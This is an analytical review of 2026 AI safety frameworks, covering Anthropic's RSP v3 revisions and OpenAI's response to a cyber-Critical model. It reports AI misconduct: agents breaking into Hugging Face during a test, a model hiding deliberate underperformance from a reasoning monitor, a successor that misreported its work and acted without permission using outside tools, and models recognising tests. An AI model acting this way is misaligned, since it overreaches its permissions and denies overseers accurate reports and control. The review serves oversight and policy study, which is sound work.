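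In the rule p × H × s > C, the cost of the safeguards, C, should affect only how high the probability p must be before a company acts. Karnofsky's account suggests that inside a company the cost also influences people's estimates of p. A default-to-safe rule is vulnerable to this because it applies only if somebody at the company is willing to say that the affirmative case has failed, which gets harder as the safeguards get more expensive.

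Anthropic's remedy was to attach less burdensome consequences to the finding. Another is to have someone outside the company make it. Mowshowitz relayed a critic's argument that if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed, though he credited the company for noticing the problem. Anthropic favours outside judges for the whole industry in the long run, but it did not give them authority over its own decisions.

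Its other main argument, set out in version 3.0, was that developers face a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on what all of them do. If one company paused to build safeguards and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Karnofsky added that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He thought that a pause on ambiguous evidence would mostly look like a false alarm.

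This is a good reason for Anthropic not to promise a pause in all circumstances. It is a weaker reason for leaving the opposite case so open, since a brief delay by a leading company might have little downside and give others time to look at the evidence. Karnofsky agreed that pausing alone to sound the alarm might one day be the best option but did not want Anthropic to commit to it in advance.

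### A strong argument, recommended to everyone

The opening of version 2.2 described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky called the move away from this implied promise the biggest change in version 3. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks every developer should take.

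| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should argue strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
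| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | The models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Security projects, full logging of AI development, alignment tests, better red-teaming, published Risk Reports | No user, state-backed team or malicious insider gains significant help towards a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

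The right-hand column still puts the burden of proof on the developer, and in places it is stricter than the old policy. For automated research, it would require controls that even the company's chief executive could not get around. But Anthropic does not commit to following that column unilaterally. It says it expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not say the same about the other two. Mowshowitz took this to mean that Anthropic does not expect to meet them.

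An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic does bind itself. All but the last depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has one, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
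- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will match their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Mowshowitz noted that the list leaves out the situation he considered most likely, in which a strong competitor with weaker safeguards is close behind. Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in that situation.

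In version 2.2, doubt was enough to require the stronger safeguards, but in version 3 it weighs against a duty to delay. That duty arises only if Anthropic first concludes that its model has crossed the research threshold and then has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies and will have to use its best judgement. For the higher levels of risk, the policy is now much closer to a rule of deploying by default.

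Anthropic makes an exception for its ASL-3 protections, which it keeps unconditionally, so doubt about whether a model has reached the lower biological threshold no longer changes much. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a post for the research organisation GovAI that gives their personal views, write that Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards and could lower them if its competitors did less. They say it now starts from more modest safeguards and raises them if its competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

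### Risk Reports instead of a gate

Anthropic must now use Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, to explain its decisions to proceed. For each threat, a report gives the evidence about the models, the safeguards, and the absolute level of remaining risk, then explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significantly more risk than models already covered. This matters for automated research because a company might use a model internally for months before selling it.

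If Anthropic judges that the AI industry is imposing a high risk, it can still proceed partly on the grounds that its own marginal risk is low. It must then compare its abilities and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe the benefits of proceeding and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it.

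This is more demanding than Google's treatment of marginal risk, which requires no announcement. But the extra duties begin only if Anthropic finds that the absolute risk is high, so the company still has the incentive Karnofsky described to find that it is low. That incentive is weaker than it was, because getting a board's approval is much less burdensome than pausing.

Karnofsky expected the reports to be more honest because their purpose is to describe the risk, whatever it is, rather than to show that Anthropic has met a standard. He also thought the company would be less likely to loosen its safeguards if its next report had to explain any change. He had already seen this happen inside Anthropic after it published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards.

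Mowshowitz thought the most important thing missing was a gate that a model must pass before release. Models were appearing about every two months, faster than the reports. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk than earlier ones. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop a release if the analysis is bad.

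The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals. Karnofsky argued that the old commitments had worked when they were ambitious but achievable, as with resistance to jailbreaks, and failed when they demanded security that nobody knew how to build. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals by starting research projects on unusually strong security and finishing an internal report on how its data retention could support better safeguards.

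According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought automated research could arrive as early as the beginning of 2027 and planned to meet most of the goals by then. But its target date for the broad improvement in security was 1 July 2027. If a model capable of automated research arrives first, the policy calls for Anthropic to report the gap but does not require it to wait.

### Redefining automated research

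The new policy dropped AI R&D-4 two weeks after Anthropic had said the threshold was hard to rule out. Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case when a model can do a junior researcher's job, although its sabotage reports may include some of the same material. The sabotage threshold that partly replaced AI R&D-4 is cautious in that it applies as soon as it is "plausible" that a model could commit serious sabotage, but crossing it commits Anthropic only to describing the risk.

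One threshold remained for automated research, and Anthropic changed it twice in less than five months:

| Version | When a model or the company crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI |
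| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | The same, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly |

Readers had pointed out that the wording of version 3.0 could mean doubling either the rate at which AI systems improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning and gave an example. If developers use three times as much compute in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

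If compute still grew only threefold, reaching the threshold would require algorithms to improve 27-fold in the year (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Doubling researchers' speed would probably not be enough, because they would still have to wait for experiments that need the same scarce chips. A company's staff could therefore become far more productive without the company reaching the threshold.

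Version 3.4 deals with a harder case, in which progress without AI would have slowed to threefold a year, perhaps because chips had become scarce, but AI kept it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate, since 3 × 3 = 9, which meets the first half of the test in version 3.1. It doesn't meet the first half in version 3.4, because the industry has sustained 9-fold growth before. Anthropic reasoned that if other factors keep slowing progress, the trend will probably continue and not accelerate, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. It also raised the standard in the second half of the test. The trend must now seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, while version 3.1 required only that it could.

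The reasoning makes sense for a threshold about runaway progress, but a company in this position would already depend on AI for half of its progress, measured in this way, and so would be exposed to much of the sabotage risk that made automated research worrying. Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure. Mowshowitz wanted one somewhere between the abilities of Opus 4.6 and the start of runaway progress. He reported that Opus 4.6, when asked, estimated that it would have sped up AI progress by about 9%, and that GPT-5.4-Pro put the speed-up from Opus 4.6 at about 30%. He thought the true figure was higher, though presumably well below the 100% that the threshold requires.

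To find that AI has doubled the rate of progress, Anthropic also has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The policy counts the threshold as crossed only if Anthropic determines that it is, so if the estimate is unclear, the threshold counts as not crossed. Under version 2.2, the same uncertainty would have counted against Anthropic.

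### Redefining novel weapons

The higher biological threshold also changed. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts, to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, from 26 May 2026, a model crosses it if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing new weapons. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes must be able to use the model to design, test and release a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

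The new definition is looser about the harm, because it covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, but stricter about how much the model must help. For example, a model might halve the time a strong team needs to design a dangerous pathogen, while the team still has to hire a leading specialist for one difficult step. That model may well have crossed the threshold in version 3.0, if the pathogen could do enough harm, because halving the time is significant help. It would not have crossed the threshold in version 3.3. A model that replaces the specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 would cross the threshold in version 3.3 but not the one in version 3.0.

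The stricter wording is easier to test in one respect, because evaluators can check whether a model matches a leading specialist at a particular step, whereas there is no agreed measure of "significant" help. Anthropic also suggests a fixed baseline, a world with only the AI models of 2023. But the definition covers the whole process, so many serious forms of help will not meet it.

Crossing this threshold only commits Anthropic to applying ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of biological and chemical requests and to advising governments on how to detect attacks. Under the old policy, crossing CBRN-4 could have meant stopping development. If Karnofsky is right about the pressure created by the prospect of stopping, Anthropic should now be more willing to say that a model has crossed the threshold.

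### Who can call for an outside review

Outside review could offset much of this reliance on Anthropic's own judgement. The policy requires it when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model counts as highly capable. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can determine that a report is significantly redacted.

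A company that has not determined whether its model crosses the research threshold therefore does not need an external review on this ground. Crossing the biological threshold doesn't trigger one either. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require external review, but that it was running trials of the process.

Version 3.2, from 29 April 2026, added a second way to start a review of a Risk Report. The Trust can now request one whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. This is an improvement because it lets a body other than Anthropic's management act on doubt. However, the review may be private, so the public might not learn what the reviewers thought.

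Neither the reviewers nor their organisations may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with only the redactions that the law requires. They have 30 days to publish their comments, and can say whether they disagree with the main claims and whether the redactions hid anything important. But Anthropic sends them the report after the chief executive has approved it, within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. The reviewers can criticise Anthropic publicly but cannot stop a release. Anthropic says it may later require the review to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

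Two smaller changes affected Anthropic's internal checks. Version 3.0 called for "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each Risk Report, while version 3.1 says only that Anthropic will seek comprehensive internal feedback. Earlier versions also promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 instead promises them a version with minimal redactions and requires Anthropic to share the full report with at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. The change matters because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much.

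### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Much of the criticism was about trust. In his first post on the new policy, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned commitments including a promise not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. One commenter on Karnofsky's post said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy tied the company's hands. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the old policy. Critics also mentioned that Anthropic's leaders have a financial interest in not pausing.

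Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, as his earlier projects had, and that his own writing had presented company commitments as a step towards regulation. He accepted that the complaints probably had some truth, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise. He thought no leading AI company would pause for long because of such a policy, so it was better to admit this early than to abandon the promise when it mattered.

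The text supports both versions of the history. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 policy widened this into the exception for less careful competitors. The commitment was therefore already conditional, but the condition was in a footnote while the promise was at the front of the document. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy whenever its board agreed. One commenter concluded that a promise anyone can change at will is not a commitment. That seems too strong, since Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards partly because it had promised to, but it is fair about what a voluntary policy can guarantee when keeping it becomes very hard.

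Williams and Freund had a rather negative view of version 3 at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. They thought openly dropping the promise to pause was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and later invoking the exception. In their view, the last option would have encouraged the company to argue that its marginal risk was small. They welcomed the reports on internal models and the fact that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

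They remained worried about the higher levels of risk. A company that pauses sends a credible signal that it thinks the danger is serious. They doubted that a report that found the risk unacceptable but justified release anyway would provoke the same reaction as a pause. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports. Because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, they thought it would in effect be "grading its own homework". They suggested that Anthropic could commit to working with outside review organisations, which would encourage people to create them, and could require its board's approval for any model above a certain level of ability.

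Mowshowitz was harsher. He could accept a strong argument as the standard only if someone trustworthy judged it, and under version 3 Anthropic judges its own arguments. He thought a company that badly wants to release a model can always produce an argument that convinces itself. He found the argument about Opus 4.6 convincing, but did not expect Anthropic to stop believing such arguments when he would. He was even less willing to leave the decision to OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. He also saw the case against giving it to a government, which could use a veto over releases to pressure companies for other reasons.

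Anthropic has changed some of what its critics objected to. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause in any circumstances, and version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews. Neither change requires Anthropic to do anything when it cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky hoped that pressure would come instead from outsiders comparing different companies' Risk Reports. That would require other developers to publish similar reports, and when Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026, no other frontier company was explaining its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

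## August to December 2026: OpenAI cannot rule out its highest cyber threshold

In 2025, doubt about whether a model had reached the High threshold caused OpenAI relatively little difficulty, because it could release the model with safeguards it had already built. Doubt about the Critical threshold was a harder problem because OpenAI had not yet described the safeguards that a Critical model would need. Version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, required it to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

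A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a general goal

Version 2 is also stricter about forecasts at this level. A model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical needs additional safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

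### Doubt on 7 August

In early August 2026 OpenAI's staff spent a few days testing Astra, an unreleased model. From those results and the views of experts, they concluded on 6 August that they could not rule out Critical. The company announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also:

- paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls
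- isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the weights
- monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing
- planned further tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations

OpenAI did not halt development altogether. Work that met the new controls could continue.

OpenAI had another reason for the slowdown besides the doubt about Astra. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts.) It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in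 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both the break-in and Astra as reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much delay the doubt about Astra would have caused on its own.

One of the new controls is a narrow rule that defaults to caution. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's framework sets no such deadline for deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

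### From doubt to determination

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model, based partly on benchmarks. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and succeeded with a different one that it remembered. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

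The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

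A working attack on real software needs much less interpretation than the tests available in biology, which are only proxies whose meaning is open to dispute. This is probably the main reason OpenAI could settle in weeks a question that Anthropic had still not settled about Claude Opus 4 after more than nine months.

OpenAI's evidence still doesn't match its definition exactly, since one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, gave it 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges. Those seven failures are weak evidence that Astra can't solve such challenges, because even if the seven were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on its success rate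 would be about 35%. OpenAI may also have elicited more capability than Irregular did, because it let Astra use the web and run up to 64 subagents at once, while Irregular's test environments had no public internet access.

A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used Irregular's result to argue that Astra was below the threshold. OpenAI deserves some credit for not doing so. But by the time it applied the label, it had concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it released Astra two days later. Holden Karnofsky worried that people at Anthropic would hesitate to declare a threshold crossed if that meant stopping, but by 1 September, declaring Astra Critical no longer meant that OpenAI had to stop.

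### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

The answer depends partly on when the duty to halt began. The announcement of 1 September also said that safeguards for a Critical model had to stop malicious users from exploiting the model's abilities, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. If the duty began with OpenAI's determination, the company did not have to halt, because it had already specified the safeguards. If it began when Astra gained the ability, OpenAI was probably developing a Critical model for part of August while it was still working out the controls. On 18 August it said that it had spent the previous weeks defining and starting to implement stronger security requirements, and that a significant number of projects were still paused while others continued.

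The first reading gives a company a reason to delay its finding. The second works only if doubt also counts, because nobody knows when a model gains an ability. OpenAI's response was between the two. It paused unprotected work because of the doubt, but did not treat the doubt as a finding.

"Specified" is also a weak requirement, because a company can describe a safeguard without showing that it works. The framework leaves the Safety Advisory Group to judge whether safeguards work, and for a Critical model the group must be confident in them during development as well as before release. For Astra, the group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

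Without the external filters, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests written to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms searched for ways around the full set of safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI found some in its own searches and says it addressed them. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also relies on filters, account bans and restricted access.

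The company appears to have broken its promise to update the framework before it had a Critical model. On 18 August it still wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, and on 1 September it applied the version 2 definition to Astra without mentioning a revision. This may not have legal consequences. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation but said that it also includes practices beyond what the law requires.

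### What the doubt cost

| | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in doubt | Helping novices with biological and similar weapons | Attacking well-protected systems without human help |
| Safeguards when the doubt arose | Built in advance | Incomplete |
| What the company did | Released the model under ASL-3 | Paused some work, tightened security and expanded monitoring |
| Length of the doubt | More than nine months, without a resolution | 25 days, ending in a Critical finding |
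| Reported costs | Moderate extra computing, some wrongly blocked questions | Delays to training and release, heavy monitoring, false alarms |

Acting on doubt was harder with Astra because the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but published no total. The only precise figure it gave was that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitored (running a model, as opposed to updating its weights). If such inference made up half of a project's computing, monitoring would add about 10% to the total.

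eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* warned that the extra computing would squeeze margins and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models, and that customers would wait longer for capable agents. Customers also bear the cost of false alarms. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards can interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but for developers who connect through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

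Security professionals without special access lose the most, because they often need a working demonstration of an attack to check whether a flaw is real. In OpenAI's test, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for these demonstrations under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. The gap was almost as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 5% and 90%, so OpenAI had imposed most of this restriction before any model reached Critical.

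### Thresholds that OpenAI still ruled out

OpenAI's other findings about Astra relied more on what the model failed to do. It treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, after the model passed three of four tests. Two of the three may be saturated, and OpenAI said laboratory studies might eventually change the conclusion. It also counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised Astra's score on one test from 63% to 90%, past the 80% mark. This is sensible because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer, so counting it as correct gives an upper estimate.

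OpenAI ruled out Critical in biology because Astra passed none of four tests of biological design. Astra came closest on the only test OpenAI had used before, scoring 0.53 against a pass mark of 0.60. This was almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI acknowledged that pass marks for the three new tests were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts, and expected to revise them.

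These failures count as evidence only if Astra was trying. To test whether it could detect deliberate underperformance, OpenAI told the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

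Astra underperformed and hid it only because OpenAI had told it to, so the result doesn't show that Astra sandbagged in the real tests. But it weakens any finding that Astra is below a threshold. It doesn't weaken the Critical finding in cybersecurity, because a model can't fake breaking into a browser.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a problem of behaviour

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* the model had got worse in two ways, in an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

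A threshold defined by what a model can do would not have caught either problem, because neither is a capability. Developers have mostly used their frameworks to assess whether a model could cause severe harm, and then whether safeguards would stop people from using it that way. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI needed to show that the model would stay within its instructions, but the company's own tests indicated that it did so less reliably than the previous version.

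OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), from July, describes an earlier case in which a model built for long tasks behaved in unwanted ways that its pre-deployment tests had not covered. The company paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access.

Like capability tests, behavioural tests are less informative when the result is reassuring. A model that deceives users in a test has shown that it can and will do so, but one that behaves well may have recognised the test. OpenAI had reported that the original Astra never tried to attack a planted target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of trials. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that seeing no failures does not establish reliability. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8%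 of tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

It isn't clear how far a formal rule determined OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Sam Altman said on television that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, OpenAI might have dropped it under any framework. In November, though, the company presented it as an example of holding back a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that customers badly wanted.

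### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a rule for an earlier stage, training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that anyone could yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unpredicted behaviour.

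The proposal reverses the usual default for training. Under version 2 of the framework, a run could continue unless the model reached, or seemed likely to reach, a threshold that called for more. Under the proposal, the developer would have to justify continuing whatever the tests of dangerous abilities had found. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover three areas:

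- **Alignment training:** Developers should clean up the training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether models recognise tests, with limits beyond which work stops. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since training on it could teach the model to hide its intentions.
- **Containment:** They should use versions of the model from the same training run to attack the isolated environment, and fix the gaps before a later version finds them.
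- **Monitoring:** They should keep records that nobody can alter, and run a live system that can alert a person and pause the run automatically.

This list gives steps for a developer to follow but no maximum level of risk that the developer must show it has stayed below. A company could follow every step and still have an unacceptable chance of disaster. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case included such a limit. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release, whereas the safety cases described in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* are about whether a system is safe to deploy.

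Mowshowitz was unsure that the proposal would be enough, but thought that full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current position.

The developer would produce the safety case, and OpenAI's later account suggests that the developer would also judge it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. "May" is weaker than the framework's rule for High and Critical models, under which the group assesses the safeguards before release. Both bodies belong to OpenAI, so an outsider has no more power to reject a safety case than to reject a finding that a model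 is below a threshold.

OpenAI's general promises also leave unclear whether it would proceed or slow down when safety is uncertain. In a September statement on AI policy, OpenAI wrote that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress, which implies slowing down when confidence is lacking. It then promised to slow or stop "when proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk", which could mean that someone must first find the risk unacceptable.

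### Proposals for a shared rule

Any company that accepts a stricter burden of proof alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to form by early 2027.

On 1 December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that such standards might require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed threshold of ability, InfoCom reported. They also wanted limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which society could raise as confidence in safety techniques grew. They argued that even a well-intentioned system could escape control if people could no longer understand what it was doing.

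They proposed defining the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in combination with other tests. It is calculated from the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, and a lower score is better. Requiring safeguards once a model passes a general level of ability would avoid much of the trouble with ruling dangerous abilities in or out, because a developer would not have to show whether the model could help a novice make a weapon.

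But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI published its own scores over time, but they came from internal code and outsiders could not verify them.

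For the first threshold, OpenAI wanted the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor a model, because it had found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. For example, when the UK's AI Security Institute told models to follow constraints on how they wrote out their reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. A model with that much control over its reasoning could in principle hide its intentions from a monitor, although the institute did not test whether Astra does so.

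OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have. A few hours before OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had presented proposals for legislation on the pace of frontier development. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident.
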